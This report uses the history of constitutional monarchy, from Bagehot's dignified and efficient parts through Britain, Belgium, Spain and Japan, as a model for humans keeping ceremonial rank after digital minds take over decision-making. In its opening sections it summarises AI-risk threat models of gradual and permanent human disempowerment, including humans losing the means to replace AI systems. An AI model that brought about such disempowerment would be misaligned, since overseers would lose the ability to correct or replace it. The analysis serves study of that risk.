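# Ceremonial standing without power as a model for human status among digital minds

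## Power, status and dignity: the terms and the question

Ceremonial standing is a recognised rank, with its own rituals, whose holder does not decide what is done. Constitutional monarchs are the familiar example. Hereditary peers, honorary presidents of clubs and retired founders of firms have lesser versions. Usually the rank once carried real authority, which has since passed to someone else.

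Ceremonial standing without power has lately interested people who think about the long-run future of artificial intelligence. If AI systems come to run most of what matters, humans might keep their honours but lose their authority, and the history of crowns and titles is one of the few sources of evidence about how that would go. The evidence is imperfect because parliaments and kings are both human, whereas in this case AI systems would be honouring humans. Using it requires distinguishing between power, status and dignity, which people often run together in ordinary speech.

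### Power, status and deference

Power is the ability to decide outcomes or to control resources that others need. In *Social Hierarchy*, a review of research on rank in groups and organisations, Magee and Galinsky (2008) define power as "asymmetric control over valued resources in social relations", and status as the extent to which others respect or admire a person or group. An observer who knows what each side wants can in principle measure who has power over whom. Status depends entirely on how others see a person or group, so an achievement that nobody notices adds nothing to it.

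On this account, power depends on need. A manager who picks the staff for a prestigious project has power only over the employees who want to be on it, and a supplier loses power over a customer who can buy the same thing elsewhere. A group can therefore lose power because others stop needing what it has, even if no one takes anything from it. Magee and Galinsky exclude influence from their definition because power may or may not produce it. The wider notion, which includes deciding outcomes, is more useful for kings, because a king can own a great deal and still decide nothing.

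Suppose the founder of a family bakery with a dozen shops has given her shares to her son. She is still called president, and her name is over every door. The staff stand up when she comes in, and she cuts the ribbon at each new shop. Her son chooses where the shops go, and the accountant, whom nobody likes, decides whose hours to cut. The founder has high status and almost no power, while the accountant has power and very little status. The staff show deference by standing up. Deference is behaviour that treats another's rank, wishes or judgement as having a claim on one's own conduct. The founder's title and her role in cutting the ribbons are her ceremonial standing.

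Now suppose the son wants to close the original shop and asks his mother first. If he would have closed it whatever she said, asking her was symbolic deference, a form of respect (such as a title, a ritual or a consultation) that gives the person no power over the decision. If he keeps the shop open because she minds, her answer decided the matter. The two conversations may look the same to an onlooker. Only a disagreement shows which kind of deference it was, because when mother and son agree, the outcome is the same either way.

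A figure like the founder is unusual, because status and power normally feed each other. People entrust resources to those they respect, as Magee and Galinsky point out, and whatever a respected person already holds tends to gain value by association. Control over resources can also win respect, and someone who loses that control may lose the respect too. For ceremonial standing to last, something has to stop the status from turning back into power and keep the loss of power from lowering the status. Magee and Galinsky also expect status without power to be hard on the person who has it, though they don't present this as a finding.

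### Two senses of dignity

"Dignity" once meant high rank. Samuel Johnson's dictionary of 1755 defines it as "rank of elevation", and in the French Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789 it refers to the privileges of public office. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dignity*, the word was not in settled use for the unearned worth of all persons until about 1830–1850. By 1948 this newer sense was common enough for the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to open with the "inherent dignity" of every member of the human family. Historians still argue over where the newer sense came from, and all the usual candidates, including Cicero and Kant, are disputed.

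In both senses dignity is a standing that others must respect. But rank is comparative. Nobody can be high unless somebody else is lower, and whoever confers a rank can often withdraw it. Equal worth is unearned, and no one has more of it than anyone else. A prisoner has no rank to speak of and, on the modern view, has exactly the worth of the judge. (The word has other uses too, for composure under insult or for living up to one's own standards, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists these separately.)

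The difference matters when someone proposes to honour humans by giving them precedence over other minds. That precedence would be dignity as Johnson understood it, but a title alone cannot settle whether humans would have dignity as the drafters of 1948 understood it.

### Bagehot's dignified and efficient parts

In *The English Constitution* (1867), the English journalist Walter Bagehot gave the related word "dignified" a technical meaning. He thought almost nothing in practice matched the constitutional textbooks of the day, which described a balance between monarch, Lords and Commons, with lawmaking and executive powers kept apart. He proposed instead that an old constitution has dignified parts, which "excite and preserve the reverence of the population", and efficient parts, which govern. In his view, a constitution needs both because it has to gain authority before it can use any.

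In 1860s England, Queen Victoria headed the dignified part and the prime minister headed the efficient part. The centre of the efficient part was the cabinet, in effect a committee that the House of Commons chose from people it trusted. The House of Lords outranked the Commons but had much less power.

Bagehot thought the dignified parts of government were useful because they win the loyalty and obedience that the efficient parts then use. He had little patience with practical men who wanted to remove any part of government that did no business. Most people, he thought, care little for the plain ends of government and respond to theatre. He believed that even clever people act largely from habit, so old institutions can count on an obedience that new ones have to earn. He added that no legislature can create reverence for a monarch where a people has not inherited it. If he was right, ceremonial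 standing is much easier to keep than to create.

All of this is an essayist's observation, not supported by systematic evidence. It also concerns a monarch's effect on onlookers, so a queen could be the most dignified part of the state in this sense even if her ministers treated her with contempt in private.

Bagehot left the sovereign three rights: to be consulted, to encourage and to warn. These are rights of voice, meaning the chance to state one's view to a decision-maker, whether or not it affects the decision. Ministers must tell the sovereign about any major act while there is still time to drop it. The sovereign may then politely tell them that the responsibility is theirs and that they will have full support, but that the plan is bad for specific reasons.

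Bagehot thought a shrewd monarch would want no other rights. After a long reign, the monarch's advice would carry weight because it would draw on memories of what happened when an earlier ministry tried the same thing. The monarch's rank would also secure a hearing, since a minister must be respectful to the monarch and cannot brush the monarch aside like a junior official.

Bagehot doubted that most monarchs would manage it. He thought that heredity produces people of average ability, that a royal upbringing educates them badly, and that a secure throne gives them no reason to work. Their ministers are among the ablest people of their time and have little wish for the monarch to take an interest in government business. So even if the law stays the same, the three rights can be worth a good deal or close to nothing, depending on what the holder knows that the minister does not.

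Later monarchs treated the three rights as a description of their role. According to Times Higher Education's *Speaking Volumes*, the future George V copied them out in 1894 while reading the book with a Cambridge professor, and Elizabeth II was still exercising them a century later at her weekly audience with John Major.

The modern British monarch retains little more than a voice. Hazell and Morris, in *If the Queen Has No Reserve Powers Left* (2017), conclude that the monarch has no political power but keeps the ceremonial and representative duties of a head of state. At the opening of each session of Parliament, Elizabeth II rode to Westminster in a state coach with a cavalry escort and read out a speech that the prime minister had prepared. She read it in the House of Lords, where she and the Lords sat while the members of the more powerful Commons stood.

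Even so, Hazell and Morris say the monarch legally retains a "deep reserve power". Reserve powers are what a ceremonial head of state may legally do without ministers' advice in a rare crisis. One of their examples is a prime minister who tries to suspend Parliament to escape a vote of no confidence. They find it hard to imagine Britain ever needing such a power. Even unused, it distinguishes a figurehead who could step in from one who could not.

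### The imagined situation

"Digital minds" are AI systems or other software that may have experiences, interests or moral status. Suppose that such minds come to outnumber humans many times over and make most of the decisions in governments, courts and firms, which then become digital institutions. Humans have good homes, good medicine and plenty of leisure. The law may still name them as sovereign, and officials may still address them with great courtesy and ask for their signatures, but hardly anything that happens depends on what they want.

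*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how humans could lose influence by small steps, describes a scenario in which humans keep sovereignty in name while AI systems carry out much of the law. Citizens find it increasingly hard to understand or criticise what their government does. They can question a human official, but an AI decision process might be too complex for them to review, and any review might itself require more AI.

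In one scenario from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), robots enter the workforce as legal persons and become the main producers and consumers. They then become the majority of the electorate, leaving humans with little political power even when they vote as a bloc. The taxonomy covers futures in which humanity dies out, so the loss of the majority is a stage on the way to extinction. The situation imagined in this report stops at that stage and supposes that humans are still comfortable.

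*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the most exact definition of permanent disempowerment. Humans have lost meaningful influence over where civilisation goes, and they will never again have a realistic means of restoring it. They might still be numerous and prosperous, with their formal authority intact. The second condition separates disempowerment from delegation, since people often hand over decisions while keeping the ability to change the goals, the rules and the person in charge. For example, a human board that lets AI systems run a company might produce the same minutes whether it has delegated its power or lost it. It has delegated if it could replace the systems tomorrow, but it has become ceremonial if it signs whatever it receives and could not replace them.

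The paper rates human agency on a scale from 0, for no meaningful influence, to 1, for strong influence. It acknowledges that this number doesn't show how influence is spread among people or which decisions they can still contest. A society could score low overall while a few humans kept a great deal of power. The imagined situation is simpler because almost no human has any power.

This forecast is disputed. In a January 2026 interview with the computer scientist David Duvenaud for 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin said that some readers of *Gradual Disempowerment*, which Duvenaud co-wrote, thought its scenarios very unlikely, while others thought them likely and not necessarily bad. Duvenaud compares the humans of such a future to kings who have become figureheads. A less kind comparison, to pets, goes back at least to a remark attributed to Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research.

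### Whether it would last, and whether it would be worth having

People who argue about figurehead humans are often arguing about two different things.

One question is durability, or whether minds that hold all the power would keep providing comfort and ceremonies for those who hold none. The answer depends on the motives of the powerful and the pressures on them, and history is directly relevant. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud says that Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because they needed them. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed", he says, and he expects that need to end. His argument applies the point about dependence from the psychology of hierarchy to a whole species. It does not settle the question, because states also support monarchs they do not obviously need, and their reasons might or might not apply to digital minds.

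The other question is what the honours would be worth to humans, even if they never lapsed. Humans might find in them real recognition, which is being acknowledged by another as someone whose claims count. They might instead find condescension, which is treatment that is kind or polite in form but conveys that the recipient is inferior. Much could depend on what the digital minds are like. If status depends on how others regard someone, and the software running the institutions has no attitudes at all, then humans would receive deferential behaviour without being respected.

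Whether ceremonial standing would last is a separate question from whether it would be worth having. Digital institutions could keep up the ceremonies for ten thousand years while the humans in them felt foolish, or the standing could greatly benefit three generations and then be cut from a budget. But durability does affect worth in one way. Political philosophers use the word domination for being exposed to another's power to interfere at will, whether or not that power is ever used. Humans whose comfort depended on the continued goodwill of digital minds would be in that position even if the goodwill never failed, so an insecure standing is worth less while it lasts. Worth may also affect durability, since people who thought the ceremonies hollow might stop attending them, which would make the rank easier to abolish.

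## How monarchs lost authority and kept the crown

The British monarchy lost its power over roughly three centuries. Parliament removed some powers by statute. Others still exist in law, but monarchs stopped using them, usually after finding that they could not make their decisions last.

In the early seventeenth century, the Stuart kings of England and Scotland governed in person through the royal prerogative, the legal powers a monarch could use without Parliament. King and Parliament fought over whether a king could tax without consent, keep a private army, set up his own courts or set aside laws Parliament had passed (Torrance, 2023, *The royal prerogative and ministerial advice*).

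### The crown abolished, restored and limited

Charles I lost two civil wars over these questions. The victorious army purged Parliament in December 1648, and the king was executed on 30 January 1649, as Edmonston recounts in *The King Gone*. On 17 March the remaining members abolished the monarchy in *An Act for the abolishing the Kingly Office in England and Ireland* (full text at British History Online). The act left no ceremonial role for a king. It barred Charles's heirs from the "Name, Title, Stile or Dignity" of king as well as from the power and the crown lands, and made it high treason to help anyone to the title. The members seem to have thought the title dangerous even without the power, presumably because a man whom people called king could raise an army.

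The abolition of the monarchy lasted eleven years. When Charles II returned in 1660, he recovered much of his father's power, and more of it in Scotland. The limits Scots had imposed on the crown in 1640–41 lapsed, and new statutes confirmed the king's control over appointments, foreign policy and the sittings of the Scottish parliament.

The next change was less drastic and lasted much longer. In 1688 William of Orange, the Dutch son-in-law of James II, landed with an army, and James fled to France. Parliament offered the throne to William and his wife Mary on the explicit basis that they would not claim the powers the Stuarts had claimed. The Bill of Rights of 1689 barred the monarch from suspending laws, levying taxes or keeping an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. William still chose his own ministers, ran foreign policy, vetoed several bills and decided when Parliament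 met.

The ban on taxing without consent then gradually weakened the powers William had kept. His wars against France cost far more than the crown's own income, so he had to summon Parliament every year for money, and members could attach conditions. In 1760 George III gave up the revenue of the crown lands in return for a fixed yearly sum, and from then on the king depended on Parliament for his household as well as his wars. If power depends on who needs whom, as Magee and Galinsky hold, much of the king's power had passed to Parliament without any further statute about his authority.

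### The last veto and the last dismissal

A bill becomes law only with the monarch's agreement, the royal assent. Queen Anne was the last monarch to refuse it, in March 1708, when she blocked a bill to settle the militia in Scotland. According to The Open University's *What is Royal Assent?*, she feared that a Scottish militia might turn against the monarchy. (The English legal year then began on 25 March, so records of the time put the refusal in 1707, and some modern accounts still do. The House of Lords' *Companion to the Standing Orders* gives 1708.)

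Anne was acting on her ministers' advice when she used the veto, as Hazell and Morris point out. Nobody took the veto away afterwards, but her successors did not use it, and this disuse eventually became a convention, a rule that people in government treat as binding although no court would enforce it. The law still allows a monarch to reject any bill, but stating only the law is "highly misleading", in the words of Public Law for Everyone's *1,000 words* (2021).

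The monarch's powers fell into disuse because ministers began to settle policy without him. This started when George I stopped attending cabinet in 1714, which Torrance attributes largely to his poor English. Ministers also began presenting a single agreed view, so a king could no longer pick out the minister who shared his opinion. He could still reject their advice, but he then had to find other ministers who could hold a majority in the House of Commons.

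In 1832 William IV refused to create the new peers that Earl Grey's government wanted to get its electoral reform through the House of Lords. Grey resigned, the Duke of Wellington failed to form a government, and the king gave way. The reform weakened his position, because governments now depended more on voters and less on royal favour.

The second attempt came in November 1834. The prime minister, Lord Melbourne, had just lost his leader in the Commons, who had inherited a seat in the Lords. According to The Victorian Web, Melbourne explained his difficulties to the king in a long private interview at Brighton, and the king used the opening to dismiss the whole ministry. Sir Robert Peel took office without a majority, and by April 1835 Melbourne was back. The Journal of Liberal History's *William IV’s dismissal of the Whig administration in 1834* reports a dispute over motive. Norman Gash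 thought that the king would accept some parliamentary reform but not reform of the Church. I. D. C. Newbould thought he believed that radical ministers were running ahead of the public. On either reading William had the legal power, used it, and got five months of the government he wanted. He lost no power in law, but no monarch since has dismissed a British government. (Some historians give 1783 as the last real dismissal.)

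Shortly before the First World War, George V considered refusing assent to a bill for Irish Home Rule. The prime minister, H. H. Asquith, wrote to him that a monarch acts on ministers' advice whether or not he agrees with it. Asquith added that ministers would "always pay the utmost deference" to his objections, but the decision was theirs. This deference was symbolic only if the king's objections never changed a minister's mind, and the letter does not show whether they did.

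Royal assent to bills is now automatic, and UK Parliament's *Royal Assent* calls it a formality. The monarch must follow formal advice from ministers. The monarch kept real power over the choice of prime minister for longer. Conservative leaders emerged from private consultations in which the palace had a part, until the party began electing its leaders in 1965.

In 2011 Parliament abolished the monarch's power to dissolve it, then restored that power in 2022. In practice the restoration benefited the prime minister, who again decides when to ask for an election. The king has more legal power than his mother had in 2017, but no more say over when elections are held.

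In 2019 Elizabeth II accepted Boris Johnson's advice to suspend Parliament for several weeks. A monarch with usable reserve powers might have stopped the suspension. Instead, the Supreme Court later ruled that the advice was unlawful and the suspension void.

### What a monarch can still bargain for

Parliament had abolished the monarchy once, and after 1689 it had less and less to fear from trying again. In *The Functions of Constitutional Monarchy*, Ginsburg, Rodriguez and Weingast use a simple bargaining game to explain how much a monarch keeps as royal power declines.

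The players are a monarch and the civilian elites, who have their own wealth. The two sides divide a surplus worth 1. The monarch gets a share *S* and the elites get 1 − *S*, unless one side prefers to fight. The monarch wins a fight with probability *p*, the winner takes the whole surplus, and fighting costs each side *c*. A fight is therefore worth *p* − *c* to the monarch and 1 − *p* − *c* to the elites.

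Peace holds if neither side expects to do better by fighting:

- for the monarch, *S* ≥ *p* − *c*
- for the elites, 1 − *S* ≥ 1 − *p* − *c*, which is the same as *S* ≤ *p* + *c*

So any split with *S* between *p* − *c* and *p* + *c* is stable. (The paper's main text subtracts an extra *c* on the elites' side, but a footnote gives the correct condition.) With *c* = 0.1, the monarch's share depends on *p* as follows.

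| Monarch's chance of winning, *p* | Least the monarch will accept | Most the elites will concede |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

In the last row the monarch is certain to lose and would accept any share, even zero. (The formula gives −0.1, but a share cannot be negative.) The elites are certain to win, but fighting would use up 0.1 and leave them with 0.9, so they would be no worse off leaving the monarch a share of up to 0.1. A monarch with no power can therefore keep at most *c*, the amount the elites would lose by fighting. In a settled democracy, removing her would mean something like a referendum, a new constitution and an angry royalist minority. The game doesn't guarantee her any share, and if the elites could remove her without losing anything, the most she could keep would fall to zero. If the game fits their case at all, humans with no chance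 against digital institutions would face the same limit.

In the paper, *p* falls as the elites gain wealth that does not depend on the crown and need the monarch's protection less. If the fall is gradual and both sides see it, the monarch can retreat in small steps. A monarch who holds 0.6 can keep all of it until *p* drops below 0.5, and then has to give up only a little at a time. Nineteenth-century Norway roughly followed this pattern. Its king could delay a bill but could not stop one that parliament had passed three times, and in 1821 he accepted the abolition of the nobility after vetoing it twice. Later in the century parliament impeached the king's ministers and won control of the government, but the king kept his throne.

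### When the two sides misjudge each other

The two sides fight when the monarch's estimate of *p*, her chance of winning, exceeds the elites' estimate by more than 2*c*, here 0.2. Suppose some shock leaves her believing that *p* is 0.5, while the elites believe it is 0.1. She will accept no less than 0.4, and they will offer no more than 0.2. No split satisfies both, so they fight, and each side suffers a loss that an agreed estimate would have prevented. When fighting would do less damage to each side, a smaller mistake is enough to start it.

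Ginsburg and colleagues take this reasoning from the political scientist James Fearon, who wrote about war between states. Their game leaves out another cause of war that Fearon described. A monarch who foresees a steep decline may fight early, while *p* is still high, because the elites cannot commit to being generous once she is weak.

Nepal is their best example of a misjudgement. Its king suspended the constitution in 1960, and the monarchy then ruled directly for thirty years. It could do so because it had kept control of the army and because the civilian elites owned little except land. In 1990, faced with mass protests, King Birendra agreed to become a constitutional monarch. His brother Gyanendra tried to restore direct rule in 2005, during a Maoist revolt. The political parties and the rebels united against him, and by 2008 Nepal had abolished the monarchy and become a republic.

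The wider European record fits the model loosely. Bogdanor (1997) observes in *The Future of Constitutional Monarchy* that only France, Portugal and Switzerland were republics before 1914, and that by the 1990s only eight monarchies remained, excluding very small states. Most of the others fell because defeat in war or resistance to constitutional change had discredited them, and few fell because of republican doctrine. Defeat is the sort of shock that shifts *p* suddenly, and a monarch who overrates *p* would be expected to resist change.

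But nobody can measure *p* in advance, and it is easy to explain any revolution afterwards as a misjudgment of *p*. Ginsburg and colleagues call their national histories plausibility probes, which is about right. Most of the European monarchies of 1914 were also later abolished without ever becoming ceremonial, which is a reason not to treat Britain as typical.

### Powers that went when someone used them

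A monarch who keeps the crown after the bargaining may still hold a few legal powers, but several European monarchs have faced consequences for using theirs.

In 1990 the Belgian parliament passed a law permitting abortion in some circumstances. King Baudouin, a devout Catholic, told the prime minister that his conscience would not let him sign it. The ministers invoked an article of the constitution meant for a king who is unable to reign, took over his powers and signed the law. Parliament restored him within two days. Belgium did not change its constitution, and laws there still need a royal signature, but the government now has a precedent for enacting a law without one.

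Luxembourg did change its constitution. In December 2008 Grand Duke Henri indicated that he would not approve a bill legalising euthanasia. The constitution then said that the grand duke "sanctions and promulgates" laws, meaning that he consents to them and then proclaims them. In March 2009 parliament deleted "sanctions", so the grand duke now proclaims laws without consenting to them. The change let Henri avoid approving a law he objected to, but it also removed his and his successors' power to block laws.

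Ginsburg and colleagues describe a smaller case from the Netherlands. During coalition talks in 2010, Queen Beatrix abruptly turned to the Labour Party to try to form a government. The attempt failed and caused delay, and the lower house took over choosing who leads such talks. Ginsburg and colleagues think this kind of reaction is one reason royal powers keep shrinking.

Sweden fits this pattern only partly. In 1914 Gustav V spoke publicly against his government's defence policy from the palace courtyard, refused to stay out of politics when the prime minister objected, and brought about the government's resignation. But by 1917 parliament had established that governments answered to it. The constitution of 1809, which gave the king alone the power to govern, stayed in force for decades more, though ministers did the governing. A new constitution, adopted in 1974 and in effect from 1975,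 removed the king's formal power to govern. The king remains head of state, but the speaker of parliament proposes the prime minister and laws need no royal signature. Some politicians wanted a republic, and a purely ceremonial monarchy was the compromise. The reform came sixty years after the courtyard speech, so it is hard to call it a punishment for using a power, and it took away powers that the monarch had long left unused.

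Monarchs who overreach do not always lose their legal powers. Denmark's Christian X dismissed his government in 1920 over the border with Germany, faced a threatened general strike and demands for a republic, and had to accept the border he had opposed. He kept the crown, and the Danish monarchy has stayed out of parliament's decisions since. In all these countries, the monarch had opposed politicians who had a majority or could get one. Monarchs who intervened against a coup or an invader often gained strength, which is part of the case for keeping them.

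### Cannadine on ceremony and power

The historian David Cannadine argued in 1983 that British royal ceremony grew grander as royal power shrank. His essay appeared in *The Invention of Tradition*, a collection on customs that look ancient but are fairly recent. For much of the nineteenth century, he wrote, royal ritual was often clumsy and seldom aimed at the general public. At Victoria's coronation in 1838, the clergy lost their place in the service and the archbishop forced the ring onto the wrong finger.

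Cannadine thought politics explained much of this. While monarchs still interfered in government, politicians had little reason to surround them with splendour that might increase their influence. From the late 1870s the monarch mattered less in politics, so organisers could stage the great jubilees of 1887 and 1897 without that worry. He also gave weight to other causes, including the popular press, the empire and competition with other capitals.

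If this is right, it helps explain how status can survive the loss of power and why it does not turn back into power. The people who govern can safely build up a monarch's rank once they are sure the monarch cannot use it against them. Parliament was not sure of this in 1649, so it outlawed even the title of king.

Other historians have questioned the timing. Linda Colley found that celebrations of the monarchy were already growing in the later reign of George III, who still had considerable influence over his ministers. Walter Arnstein pointed out that the young Victoria regularly opened Parliament in style, but mostly avoided the ceremony after her husband died in 1861. In that ceremony at least, splendour and royal influence declined together for a time.

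Bogdanor calls it "facile" to explain the monarchy's changes by the invention of tradition, as though the institution had consciously remade itself. He thinks institutions can rarely do that. In his account, a mass electorate wanted a visible person to stand for the state, and the monarchy met a need that few people could have put into words. He adds that the institution took its modern form under Victoria largely against her wishes.

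This objection counts more against the word "invention" than against Cannadine's pattern, which could hold even if nobody planned it. Some of the new grandeur was contrived, however. Bogdanor also reports that Disraeli, as prime minister, deliberately used the Royal Titles Act of 1876, which led to Victoria's title of Empress of India, to tie the monarchy to the empire and to his own party's interests.

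## Why states keep a monarch who has no power

The difficulty of removing a powerless monarch helps explain why countries tolerate the monarchs they have, but not why some countries have brought a monarchy back. Spain put a king on the throne in 1975 after 44 years without one, and Cambodia restored its monarchy in 1993, having abolished it in 1970.

Ginsburg and colleagues think a monarch without power provides a valuable service, which they call crisis insurance. They use two more games to show how it works.

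### The price of insurance

In the second game the country is a republic. Two parties compete for office and share a surplus worth 1, and *p* is now the first party's chance of winning a fight against the second. With probability *q*₁ times are good, and each party accepts its share. Otherwise there is a crisis. For example, one party may suspect the other of planning to cancel elections and decide to strike first. The parties no longer agree on their relative strength, so at least one prefers to fight. Fighting reduces each side's payoff by *c*.

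The third game adds a monarch with no power, and each party pays *R* towards her upkeep. In a crisis she talks to both sides. With probability *q*₂ she finds a new split that both prefer to fighting, with *S*′ going to the first party and 1 − *S*′ to the second. If she fails, they fight as they would in a republic. The first party's expected payoff is calculated on the assumption that the parties pay *R* in good times too.

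| | Republic | Monarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Good times | *S* | *S* − *R* |
| Crisis, and mediation would work | *p* − *c* | *S*′ − *R* |
| Crisis, and mediation would fail | *p* − *c* | *p* − *c* − *R* |

Ginsburg and colleagues conclude that both parties do better with a monarch, provided *R* is "not too large". They say the parties gain when mediation works and are as well off as in a republic when it fails. The second claim leaves out *R*. When mediation fails, a party gets *p* − *c* − *R*, compared with *p* − *c* in a republic. The parties also lose *R* in good times, when there is nothing to mediate.

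The paper does not work out how large *R* can be, so the derivation here is this report's own. Suppose that each party pays *R* in every period, and that the monarch's settlement matches the parties' strength, so that *S*′ = *p*. Successful mediation then saves each party exactly *c*, the cost of the fight. The chance that any given period brings both a crisis and a successful mediation is (1 − *q*₁) × *q*₂. Both parties therefore gain from having a monarch only if

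*R* < (1 − *q*₁) × *q*₂ × *c*

With a 5% risk of crisis, an even chance of successful mediation and *c* = 0.3, each party should give up at most 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.0075, or 0.75%, of the surplus. Once a crisis has begun, the limit rises to 15%, twenty times as much, so a monarch is much easier to justify during a crisis than before one.

The settlement also has to be fairly even. If *S*′ is 0.1 higher than *p*, mediation saves the first party 0.4 but the second only 0.2, so the most the second should pay falls to 0.005. If humans could mediate anything for digital institutions, the same limits would apply to institutions that kept them as mediators.

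Many republics have someone else who could mediate. If a ceremonial president would succeed 40% of the time, a monarch who succeeds 50% of the time is worth at most an extra 0.0015 to each party. Ginsburg and colleagues think the comparison could go either way. A parliament can choose a president for good judgement, which helps the president tell a real crisis from an ordinary quarrel, but people may be more willing to listen to a monarch. Courts can also settle disputes if the public respects them, but many lack that respect or take sides. Pakistan's courts have approved every military coup in the country's history.

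The weak point of the third game is *q*₂, which makes the monarch's success a matter of chance. The model shows what mediation is worth but not why anyone would heed a mediator without power. Ginsburg and colleagues answer that a monarch is a focal point, something people can coordinate on because each expects the others to do so.

### Spain in 1981

On 23 February 1981 Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero and 200 armed Civil Guards burst into the Spanish Congress during a vote on a new prime minister. They held the deputies and ministers hostage for 18 hours. General Jaime Milans del Bosch sent tanks into Valencia. A third officer, General Alfonso Armada, had once served in the royal household and hoped to lead a coalition government after the crisis. All three claimed to speak for King Juan Carlos, according to Ara's *The documents from February 23rd support the official version of the coup*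 (2026).

During the 1981 coup attempt, Spain's king heard the assault on the radio at 6:22 in the evening (Artiles Garcia and Iniguez De Onzono, 2026, *Spain releases secret 1981 coup documents after 45 years*). Shortly after one in the morning, he appeared on television in military uniform, denounced the coup and ordered the armed forces back to barracks. He was also speaking to key generals one by one, and the coup collapsed within hours.

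A general deciding whether to join the coup had to guess what the other generals would do. While the plotters could claim the king's backing, he might expect many of the others to join. After the broadcast, he knew that the king opposed the coup and that the others knew it too. Juan Carlos only had to make it hard for the plotters to coordinate, not defeat them. The Socialists won the next election, so a monarchy that conservatives had insisted on keeping ended up protecting the left.

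Historians still lack much of the record. The 153 documents that the Spanish government released in February 2026 are about a quarter of those it has located. They support the official account, and nobody has proved that the king approved the plot. But Ara's *What do the 23-F papers leave unresolved?* (2026) notes that the palace had been in contact with regional commanders before the king sent them a formal message at 10:35 that night, and that the files do not disclose those conversations. Ara's *The 23-F documents reveal suspicions of "confidential interviews"* also reports that a 1982 intelligence note records suspicions that he met some of the plotters privately before their trial.

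Two wartime cases suggest that a monarch whose only leverage is the threat to abdicate can still sway a government, either to resist a foreign power or to give in to it. After Germany invaded Norway, the king told his divided cabinet that he would abdicate if it advised him to recognise Vidkun Quisling's puppet government, and the cabinet refused to do so. In neutral Sweden, Gustav V threatened to abdicate unless the parties accepted a German demand to move troops across the country, and they accepted it.

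Thailand comes closest to an actual choice between the second and third games. In 1932 a civilian faction and a military faction led a coup against the absolute monarchy. Neither trusted the other, and they decided to keep a king without power. Sixty years later King Rama IX summoned the leader of a recent coup and the leader of the protests against him, and rebuked them both on camera. The violence subsided. But Thailand has had about two dozen coups and attempted coups since 1932. Ginsburg and colleagues say that none succeeds without immediate submission to the king, so his acceptance can evidently complete a coup.

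### Australia in 1975

Reserve powers let a head of state do more than mediate. Ginsburg and colleagues repeat an old comparison with a fire extinguisher, which people keep in working order but hope never to use. The difficulty is that somebody has to decide what counts as an emergency.

In Australia a governor-general exercises the monarch's powers. In 1975, Gough Whitlam's Labor government could not get its budget through the Senate, which the opposition controlled. The governor-general, Sir John Kerr, dismissed Whitlam without giving him a final chance to resolve the deadlock, and made the opposition leader, Malcolm Fraser, prime minister. Fraser got the budget passed, Kerr called an election, and Fraser's side won a very large majority.

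The deadlock was over and voters had endorsed the new government, but critics still accused Kerr of taking sides, and he resigned in 1977. The general view is that he acted too early. In the third game the monarch finds a settlement that both parties prefer to fighting, whereas Kerr gave one party what it wanted. The election could not show whether Whitlam and the Senate would have compromised if Kerr had waited.

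Ginsburg and colleagues treat the affair as an exception, and note that such breakdowns usually involve the monarch's representative rather than the monarch. The constitutional lawyer N. W. Barber (2024), in *What's The Point of Constitutional Monarchy?*, sees a difficulty for monarchs too. British scholars disagree about whether the king must veto a bill if the prime minister advises him to. Some say he must always follow advice, while others say that rule exists to protect Parliament, so he should refuse. If a prime minister ever gave that advice, the king would have to choose between these views and could not stay neutral.

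Keeping a monarch as insurance can also make politicians careless. If they expect the monarch to step in, they have less reason to settle their own disputes and may appeal to the palace too often. A monarch who almost never intervenes avoids this problem but has little practice when a real crisis comes.

### A symbol that others can use

Ginsburg and colleagues also think that a monarch hinders demagogues. A populist leader typically claims to be the one true voice of the people, but where a king or queen already stands for the whole nation, the populist can become at most a disruptive party leader. Among the European countries for which they cite figures, all the constitutional monarchies are in the lower half for populist vote share. In *Why the Sacral Still Matters*, published in Cato Unbound, Stephen Davies repeats a related argument from George Orwell, that fascism failed in Britain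 partly because the king who had the pomp was powerless, and the country was run by dull men in suits.

Italy is an awkward case for this theory because it had a king throughout Mussolini's rule. Vincent Geloso, who favours keeping ceremonial monarchies, accepts in Cato Unbound's *Do Not Confuse Appearance and Function* (2021) that the Italian crown could not survive the disgrace of having let fascism rise. In 1930s Japan, militarists governed in the name of an emperor who did not stop them. A monarch may keep a politician from becoming the symbol of the nation, but a politician who can speak for the monarch may not need to be that symbol.

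Japan's earlier history shows both the value of such a symbol and its danger to the people who maintain it. Davies calls Japan the best example of ceremonial monarchy, since for most of its history the emperor performed rituals while others governed. From 1603 the Tokugawa shoguns, a line of hereditary military rulers, held power. In 1615 they issued a code for the imperial court that directed the emperor to devote himself to learning and regulated court ranks and appointments. Yet each shogun received his title from the emperor. The Tokugawa had won their position in battle, and the appointment made their rule lawful.

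This suited the shoguns for about two and a half centuries. Then the United States sent warships to demand that Japan open its ports. In 1858 the shogunate asked the emperor to approve a commercial treaty with the Americans. He refused, and the shogunate signed it anyway. This showed that its deference was symbolic, and its enemies could now accuse it of defying the throne. By 1868 they had overthrown the shogunate in the emperor's name. The constitution that followed let the emperor choose ministers, but according to Ginsburg and colleagues he had little influence in practice.

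Cannadine's account of British ceremony suggests that rulers can safely honour a monarch they no longer fear. The shoguns had little to fear from the emperor, who had no army, but rival lords with armies could use his name against them. If the first shoguns had abolished the throne, they would have lost the source of their title, but their rivals would have had no emperor to rally around.

### Reassurance and legitimacy

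People who think their opponents might take everything from them may strike first, even if the danger is small. Ginsburg and colleagues argue that keeping a monarch calms this fear, especially among conservatives, who see the crown as a sign that property and religion are safe. General Douglas MacArthur, who ran the American occupation of Japan, kept the emperor on the throne after the Second World War. Conservatives then cooperated with the occupation as it carried out massive land reform. Spanish conservatives got their monarchy in the 1970s and later lived through a long period of Socialist government.

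A monarch who reassures people makes crises rarer, which is a separate benefit from resolving them. In the earlier example, suppose that a monarch also cuts the risk of a crisis from 5% to 4%. If the parties' ordinary shares match their strength, the most each should give up for a monarch rises from 0.0075 to 0.009.

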